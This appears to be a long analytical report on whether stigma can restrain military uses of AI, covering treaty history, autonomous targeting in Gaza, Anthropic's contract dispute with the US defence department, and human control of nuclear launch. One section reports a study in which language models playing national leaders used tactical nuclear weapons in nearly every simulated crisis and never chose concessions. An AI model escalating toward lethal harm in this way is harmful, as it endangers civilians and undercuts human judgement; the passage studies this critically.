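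The same software serves both civilian and military customers. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, is an ordinary commercial product that US intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. A stigma on such a product would fall mostly on people doing nothing wrong, which is a good reason to doubt that one will form.

Stigmatizing one use avoids that problem, but shame only works if someone can identify the offender. A government accused of letting a machine choose whom to kill can reply that an officer approved the strike, and critics will rarely be able to prove otherwise. This seems the most serious objection, because it applies however carefully campaigners define the use they oppose.

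The objection that too many people profit from AI for stigma to attach to its military use is weaker. The chemical industry is enormous, yet American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The treaty left nearly all of their business alone and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Companies that profit from AI have reason to defend the technology in general, but much less reason to defend a use that earns them little.

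### A ban that depends on purpose

Negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention raised a similar problem, because some chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. Phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War, is also used to make plastics. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. The treaty could not ban every such substance without crippling the chemical industry, and a short list of banned poisons would have missed any invented later.

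The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

An ink maker that holds a few tonnes of thiodiglycol and sells a matching amount of ink complies with the rule. If it held hundreds of tonnes of the same chemical and had no customers for ink, it would probably be in breach. Inspectors can look for evidence of intent by measuring the factory's stock and comparing it with its orders. The treaty also lists chemicals that members must declare, but the lists guide inspection and don't define what counts as a weapon. Chlorine isn't on any of them, but using it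 as a weapon still violates the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but it doesn't stop a government that has decided to break it. Syria joined in 2013, and its forces attacked with chlorine the following year. Other governments condemned the attacks, but nobody proposed banning chlorine itself, as we would expect if the stigma attaches to using chlorine as a weapon rather than to the chemical.

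The exception for law enforcement has caused more trouble, because a rule based on purpose leads to disputes about which uses serve that purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing relatives of the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Whether the treaty allowed this depended on what "law enforcement" covers. The members did not decide until 2021 that using aerosols of this kind was inconsistent with the exception.

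Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI because models can be copied at almost no cost, which leaves an inspector with no equivalent of the tank to measure. Some physical evidence of purpose exists, such as the missing antennas and the code of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, but investigators found it only after people had died.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that a stigma on one use of a technology can survive alongside a large civilian industry. It is much weaker evidence that a careful definition can create a stigma, because gas had already carried one for decades when diplomats wrote the convention's purpose-based definition.

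### Rules written before the weapon arrived

A few times, governments have made rules for a weapon before armies had used it much. Campaigners initially hoped they would do the same for autonomous weapons.

In the 1860s armies were developing bullets that exploded on impact. The first versions exploded only against hard surfaces and were meant for ammunition wagons, but by 1867 some bullets could also explode inside a human body. Russia offered to renounce them if others did. The resulting St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Explosives were already a general-purpose technology, useful in quarries as well as in artillery, and the weight limit restricted one use without affecting the others.

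The 19 signatories were all European, and Britain made sure the ban applied only to wars among them, so that it could still use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s Britain began making a weapon the drafters had not foreseen, the dum-dum bullet, which expands in the body instead of exploding. The government could truthfully say that the declaration didn't cover it, but found it harder to answer the charge that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit. The Hague conference of 1899 extended the ban to expanding bullets, partly because Britain's rivals expected this to hurt Britain most. By 1907 Britain had accepted the extended ban out of concern for its reputation, although some soldiers still wanted the bullets.

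Governments had less success restricting bombing from the air. The 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates objected mainly to the balloons' inaccuracy and expected better airships soon. The ban was not generally renewed in 1907, when France, Germany and Italy, which had all made progress in aviation, opposed it. Britain had refused to accept the original ban but now supported an extension, because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Royse's rule that law mostly restricts ineffective weapons doesn't account for this, since states can also support banning a weapon that looks useful if they expect their rivals to make better use of it.

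An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorise them, but no power adopted the rules. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Some delegates objected that airliners could carry bombs too, so a country could scrap its bombers and keep much of its ability to bomb.

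This is the closest historical parallel to the general-purpose objection, and the objection helped defeat the proposal. But the proposal might well have failed even if civil aviation had not existed, because air forces thought bombing might decide wars and colonial powers were using it against rebels.

The rules on bombing did have some lasting effect. In 1915 France justified its first large raid on German factories by saying that they made poison gas, so it evidently felt that the bombing needed an excuse. The League cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed rules for attacking targets on land from the air. That agreement took 78 years, and the Second World War came in between, so it offers only limited encouragement for a new ban.

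Blinding lasers better support the view that a stigma can be narrow. By the 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and communicate, and nobody was going to ban lasers altogether. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban on blinding weapons in 1986, but many governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. The ICRC gathered evidence from doctors, psychologists and lawyers, and published a pamphlet, *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, which linked the lasers to soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Supporters of a ban pointed out that no country still blinded criminals, though many still executed them.

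Early in 1995 two anti-personnel lasers went on sale, and governments took more interest. The United States reversed its position and cancelled its own programme. That October, members of the CCW adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding with any laser. The United States and Britain secured the narrower ban, which doesn't cover accidental injuries from lasers built for other tasks.

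The ban has held, but armies had seen limited value in the weapon, so low utility explains the outcome about as well as stigma does. Still, the episode rebuts the strong version of the general-purpose objection, because governments banned one use of a very common technology without restricting its other uses.

Blinding lasers were easier to ban than bombing because blinding is a distinct injury and armies had other ways to disable a soldier, whereas many air forces wanted aircraft mainly for bombing. Autonomous targeting looks more like bombing, since it causes no distinct injury and its value to armies is probably rising. It is also too late to make a rule before autonomous targeting is first used. If governments agree on a later rule, they may be able to use the definitions that campaigners and diplomats have already worked out, as the drafters of 1899 used the earlier declaration on explosive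 bullets.

### What the campaign copied from earlier ones

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. The campaign against autonomous weapons then had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and 30 governments supported a ban. Rosert and Sauer expected it to fail unless it stopped repeating methods that had suited different weapons.

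The main legal argument of the campaign against autonomous weapons was that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. A similar argument had worked against mines, which explode under anyone, but better software could make it obsolete for autonomous weapons. The phrase "killer robots" was memorable but made the problem sound futuristic, an impression that had already delayed action on lasers. The campaign also treated autonomous weapons as a category, like mines, although autonomy is a feature of how people and machines share a task.

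Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also wanted a legal duty to keep humans in control, which would apply to every weapon, so no one would have to define a category of weapon. They advised against leaving the CCW because no influential government was ready to lead a separate process as Canada had done on mines. Instead, they suggested pressing the CCW to decide by majority vote.

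People have died in attacks in Ukraine where software chose the final target, so the weapons are no longer hypothetical. The campaign has also moved closer to the advice, as it now speaks of "digital dehumanisation" and proposes both prohibitions and a duty of human control. The CCW still works by consensus.

The drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues suggests that Rosert and Sauer were right to worry about the argument from errors, since most respondents came to favor an autonomous drone when it was slightly safer. Their hope that an argument about dignity would do better has less support, because moral messages about nuclear weapons had little effect in Sagan and Valentino's study. The dignity argument might have more effect because it is newer to most people, but it is also more abstract than a photograph of a child who has lost a leg.

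### Software that recommends targets

A duty of human control doesn't help much if the human just approves what the software proposes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. If both figures are right, some 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

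The officers also said that the army would accept killing 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. People working from paper files under that rule would have killed many civilians too. A critic could therefore condemn the software, the haste or the permitted number of deaths, but only the objection to the software is specifically about AI.

A stigma can form without a distinct object. Soldiers regard shooting prisoners as a disgrace, even though they use the same rifle in battle. But a body with bound hands shows what happened, while a ruined house doesn't show that someone approved the strike hastily. Outsiders know about the 20-second approvals only because some officers chose to talk.

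Governments seem to think the public would object to software that decides by itself. Israel denied the account instead of defending the practice. The US military has confirmed using AI in the Iran conflict but says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This fits the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, in which people rated target identification well above autonomous killing. But the assurance is weak evidence of restraint because it is easy to give. It may even protect the practice, because if a human signature is what makes a strike acceptable, an army can keep requiring one while allowing less time for it.

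Campaigners would probably do better with a definite standard, such as a minimum time per target or a second, independent source of evidence. People could then condemn a violation without having to judge how carefully an officer was thinking. An officer could still spend the minimum time doing something else. No army is known to have given up targeting software because of the reports from Gaza.

### Companies that refuse a use

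Software companies might restrain armies even if governments don't, since they know what they are selling and employ people who may object. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Like the chemical treaty, the pledge defined what was banned by its purpose, and Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

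Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. OpenAI had dropped a general ban on military uses a year earlier. The main changes by then were in the perceived threat from rivals, as with the five countries that left the mine treaty, and in the money available for defence work. Neither company's decision followed a discovery that AI weapons were less harmful than people had thought.

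Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute over two limits on the department's use of Anthropic's AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

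Anthropic's reasons for refusing were mixed. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In public he said that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The objection to autonomous weapons rests largely on reliability, so the refusal is ambiguous evidence of a stigma.

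The limits also existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so even the company that made the software could not have told whether a human was in charge.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had "many other vendors to choose from". Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might spy or commit sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

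Replacing Claude took the department months. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September its chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

One company's refusal achieves little if the buyer can turn to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies could each supply the software and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the buyer will probably find a supplier even though each company is likely to say no. A stigma shared across the industry, or a law, would make the companies more likely to refuse together.

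There are some signs of shared feeling. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and so did retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But free-speech groups and technology trade associations filed briefs too, and someone can think the government treated a company unfairly without objecting to autonomous weapons.

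Thayer (2026), defending the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. The concern is reasonable because officers need to know what their tools will do, and voters didn't elect Anthropic. Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. Thayer's argument supports buying from another supplier better than it supports blacklisting Anthropic.

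The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably grant it.

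Neither ruling decides whether software may choose human targets. The California court said the department is free to pick its own suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would lift the penalties without restoring its limits. Suppliers are also losing other ways to enforce such limits. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on. European companies would have to rely on their contracts too, since the EU's AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

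The penalties for refusal may matter more than the lost limits. The California court found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which amounts to an attempt to stigmatize refusal. Google gave up one contract in 2018 to satisfy its employees, but a company that refuses now has to consider whether it will also lose the rest of its government business and its customers among defence contractors.

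## Keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands

Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons should be the easiest military use of AI to renounce, because it would benefit most states little and a mistake could start a nuclear war. Most nuclear states have promised to keep the decision with people, but their promises differ in scope, and a few states might have reasons to let a machine decide.

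### What the nuclear states have promised

Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the public statements. These are the main ones.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
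| November 2024 | United States, China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
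| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |

Pakistan has also endorsed the principle. The list has no statement from Israel or North Korea.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This matters because China had not joined the United States, Britain and France in their similar promise of 2022, and because China and the United States are rivals. But the understanding is one sentence in the record of a meeting, with no inspections and no definition of control. Biden left office two months later, but the Trump administration has kept the American commitment, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one president's views.

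The wording of these promises affects how much of the process can be left to software. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. If software detected an attack, recommended a response and drafted the order, a president who approved it within a minute would still be keeping their promise. The Western promise also covers "informing" the decision, so people would have to take part in judging whether an attack was under way, though it doesn't specify how much of that judgment they must make themselves.

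### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. It led a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their forces. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

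The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained.

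In 2025, Britain, France and the United States opposed a text on human control, three years after promising to maintain such control themselves. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given on behalf of all three, says the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeats their commitment to human control.

The resolution also goes further than their commitment. The first operative paragraph of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, not only the launch decision. The second urges nuclear states to publish doctrines explaining how they ensure this, and to voluntarily inform other governments about it. A government that hopes to automate part of its warning network could reasonably see this as a constraint, although General Assembly resolutions of this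 kind are not legally binding.

Russia may have had a different reason. In December 2024 it had objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. The United States was also hostile to UN involvement in general. It voted against a separate resolution on military AI, after voting for a similar one a year earlier, and explained that it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI".

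Some governments that took Mexico's concerns seriously were also dissatisfied. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text to win over nuclear states that "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text neglected what human control requires in the nuclear field specifically, and how AI might reduce the risk of war. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

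Diplomacy in 2026 did not bring the nuclear powers much closer together. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June for the first discussion of military AI under UN auspices. In July the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice.

In November, Mexico's foreign minister was still promoting an initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). In early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for keeping nuclear weapons under human control, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*).

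### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons seems useless to a state only if people will still be alive to order retaliation. Soviet leaders doubted this in the early 1980s because they feared that American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow within minutes and kill the people authorized to order a nuclear attack, leaving no one to order the launch of thousands of Soviet warheads.

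The Soviet answer was a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union tested it in November 1984 and put it into service soon afterwards. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officials, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it as an officer, and from the American researcher Bruce Blair, who described it publicly in 1993.

According to Yarynich, Perimeter stayed dormant until a senior leader switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground shock, radiation and changes in air pressure. If it detected them, it checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could then fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving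 missiles.

On this account, the system determined who could launch, but people still decided whether to do so. Other former officials described a more automatic system. David Hoffman, who interviewed several of those involved for *The Dead Hand* (2009), writes that Soviet leaders considered and rejected a version with no people in it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since automated the launch decision.

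Perimeter was also secret, which is strange for a deterrent, because an enemy can't fear a system it has never heard of. Yarynich thought it was partly meant to calm the Soviet leaders. Leaders who are warned of an attack and expect to be dead in ten minutes may feel forced to launch at once, but if they believe retaliation is assured, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. The best argument for some automation is therefore that it could make an accidental war less likely.

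A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows who might be tempted. Let a be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack that automatic retaliation would prevent, and f the yearly chance that the system launches by mistake. If the two disasters are equally bad, automation is worth having only if

a > f

For a country with missile submarines hidden at sea, a is close to zero, because an enemy already expects retaliation. But suppose a country with a few vulnerable missiles faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a disarming attack, and automatic retaliation would halve that chance. Then a is 0.5 percent, and the country would gain from a system it expected to fail once in a thousand years.

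A government would have trouble finding out whether the system was that reliable. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand years, engineers would need to run it for roughly 3,000 years without a failure. Simulated attacks can supplement experience, but only for the kinds of false alarm that somebody has thought of. A cautious government should therefore assume a higher f than its engineers promise.

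Fearful states also have alternatives to a machine. A leader can authorise officers in advance to retaliate if the capital is destroyed. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do in that case. A machine therefore has a fairly small advantage over an officer in a bunker or a submarine. The advantage might look larger to a dictator who doesn't trust his generals with nuclear weapons, or who suspects they would see no point in killing millions of people after the war was lost.

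North Korea seems the country most likely to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. A law it adopted in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. "Automatically" may only mean that officers would follow a standing order, and there is no public evidence that a computer would launch the missiles. But the law shows that North Korea wants its enemies to think that killing its leader won't prevent retaliation. The killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026 probably made the fear of such an attack seem more reasonable.

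*AI Arms and Influence* cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can also make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less control over whether they are carried out. If AI gets better at finding mobile missiles and submarines, more states may come to fear a disarming first strike. Automatic launch has little value for countries whose forces are currently safe from such a strike, but that could change if their forces become vulnerable.

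### Warning and advice before the decision

AI is more useful in the steps before a launch decision. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. Officers need part of that time to determine whether the attack is real, so software that interprets sensor data faster could give a president more time to think.

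The United States has already begun to connect AI with nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan for a joint command system in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. AI output could therefore shape what the president hears, though this doesn't mean that AI will advise a president to launch.

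No nuclear state has promised to keep AI out of this work, and the Arms Control Association finds no agreed limits on how states may use it. Klare cites experts who warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and lead to a hasty launch. A president with six minutes to respond to a high-confidence warning may have little more room for judgement than the Israeli officers who reportedly approved targets in 20 seconds.

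The best-known false alarm shows how a person can catch a warning system's error. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. There was no attack, and reflected sunlight had apparently set off the alarm.

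Petrov, who is often cited as proof that a human must stay in the loop, reasoned mostly about enemy strategy, and a well-designed program could include the same consideration. His willingness to doubt the equipment in a situation its designers had not foreseen would probably be harder to build in. This is a reason to keep a person in the loop, and to give that person time and independent information. The United States has looked for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, and a useful commitment might be to keep AI from interpreting both.

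### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which examined what language models do when they play the leaders themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as verbal descriptions without numbers. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

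At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats. The rate for individual players was lower, averaging about 76 percent. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Because each game had two players, these rates are high enough for at least one player to use nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

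All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. The models therefore recognised a limit at general war, but not at the first nuclear explosion. They never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing.

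GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. This is a good reason not to infer from peaceful test results that a model would be safe in a crisis.

### Whether human fear prevents nuclear war

Payne suggests that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they don't feel fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were intensely afraid during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Payne raises the possibility that the nuclear taboo rests partly on such reactions. If so, a machine would lack that restraint even if it never malfunctioned.

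That seems plausible, and some evidence besides the games supports it. In a 2024 study that the paper discusses, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. Reid Pauly studied American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though nobody would really have died.

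But Payne's games can't show that fear makes the difference, since no people played them. The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and won the game if it gained enough. A nuclear attack on conventional forces brought an additional advantage. Some models were told that an opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. Human players who wanted to win might have used nuclear weapons fairly often under these rules too.

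The models may also have learned from Cold War strategists, many of whom wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as if they were usable. In that case, the games reflect what people have written about nuclear war more than what a mind without fear would do. Payne also suggests that the taboo may be untested among humans, who have faced few crises as severe as the simulated ones and might break it under the same pressure.

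Twenty-one games are too few to separate these explanations, and newer models have replaced all three that took part. A better experiment would have people and models play under identical rules, and in one version of the game escalation would bring no territory. If the models still used nuclear weapons much more often than people did, the case for human inhibition would be considerably stronger.

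Emotion doesn't always make people more restrained. Anger and humiliation can push a leader towards an attack, and panic can make a false alarm look real. Reluctance to launch also weakens deterrence, because an enemy has less to fear if it expects the officers who survive its attack to refuse a pointless retaliation. A frightened government might therefore replace people with machines, even though this reluctance makes people safer custodians of nuclear weapons.

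### Why human control is weak evidence of stigma

All three accounts predict that people will keep the launch decision, so if people still have it in twenty years, that will be little evidence for the stigma account in particular. In its 2022 strategy, Britain urged other nuclear states to make similar commitments, which fits the tradition account at least as well as the stigma account.

Governments mostly give practical reasons. The preamble to the 2025 resolution lists malfunction, hacking, misleading output and shortened decision times, all of which could lead to an unintended war. António Guterres came closer to a moral objection when he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", though a supporter of either of the other accounts could agree with him.

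The votes are ambiguous too. Six nuclear-armed states were willing to vote publicly against human control of nuclear command, so they can't have expected much disgrace. Yet three of them restated their commitment to human control when explaining their votes, which suggests they thought opposing it outright would look bad.

The Soviet decision on Perimeter is more informative than any of this, because the Soviet leaders had a use for automatic retaliation. If Hoffman is right, they feared a strike on Moscow and considered a machine that would retaliate without them, but still left the launch decision to officers in a bunker. The public record doesn't show whether they distrusted the sensors, which the utility account can explain, or trusted them and rejected full automation anyway, which would be closer to a taboo.

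## Which states promote weapon bans and which resist

Nearly all of the 118 governments that voted in 2025 for human control over nuclear command have no nuclear weapons, while six of the nine that voted against it have them. A cynic would expect states to resist limits on any weapon they gain from and to promote limits on weapons they can't build or fear facing. If the cynic is right, a campaign against a weapon will mostly win over governments with nothing to give up. We can test this by looking for governments that argued against their own advantage.

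### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States seemed to give up a military advantage voluntarily on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. It had one of the most advanced programmes in the world, and no treaty required it to stop. Nixon limited research to defence and asked the Pentagon to plan how to dispose of its stocks.

Nixon's government expected to lose little by giving up germ weapons. Germs take days to disable anyone, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an attack could infect people across a very large area, so the weapons probably worked. But the United States already had nuclear weapons for killing on that scale. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered asking him about keeping a few germ weapons as a deterrent. "If somebody uses germs on us,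 we'll nuke 'em," Nixon reportedly answered.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that the United States had more to gain from nobody having biological weapons. They were cheap compared with nuclear weapons, so by developing them the United States was helping to create a weapon that would let much poorer states threaten it with mass destruction.

Nixon had other reasons to renounce biological weapons. The Vietnam War had made his government unpopular, and an apparent nerve gas accident in Utah had killed thousands of sheep the year before. Not everyone agreed that the weapons were useless, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological option. But while Nixon gave up a weapon he didn't need, he kept tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam and his commanders were asking for.

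One can write this reasoning as a comparison. Let g be what a state would gain from having the weapon, h the harm it expects if others have it, and c the share of that harm a ban would prevent. A purely self-interested state supports the ban if

c·h > g

Nixon saw almost no military value in biological weapons, so even a ban that other states might break was worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

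The 1969 decision therefore fits the cynic's claim once rivals' gains are included. A leading power may promote a ban on a weapon it could make better than anyone else if weaker states would benefit more from the weapon. A government that supported a ban even though g was clearly larger than c·h would be evidence for the stigma account.

### When the supporters have little to give up

The states that expect to gain most from autonomous weapons are mainly those with large armies and software industries. This makes a stigma harder to build, because a government that condemns a weapon it could never make gives up nothing, and the states that have the weapon can dismiss its objections as an attempt to disarm them. For example, none of the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons has nuclear weapons.

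States that own a weapon also influence norms through how they use it. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, give the example of air defence systems, whose operators often have only a short time to veto an attack. This reduced human role has become normal without governments ever agreeing that it was enough, and diplomats from a hundred countries without such systems had little say.

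A stigma can still influence states when its promoters are self-interested. The Soviet campaign against nuclear weapons was self-interested, but it affected American leaders because many of their own voters and allies agreed with it. Unequal usefulness seems to matter most when the only people who object to a weapon live in countries that don't have it.

### Five days in Geneva

The CCW review conference in November 2026 was the best opportunity so far to see which governments would accept binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

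In September a UN expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had asked for late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The United States argued that humanitarian law already governs how states fight, and it preferred something like guidelines to a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey took the same view. American diplomats also formally asked at least six governments for support.

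Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 to produce a draft protocol on AI weapons, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, which would also have produced a draft protocol. Such a protocol would bind the states that accepted it.

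Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Even so, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Its count is about three quarters of the membership, though it apparently includes states that were only open to binding rules.

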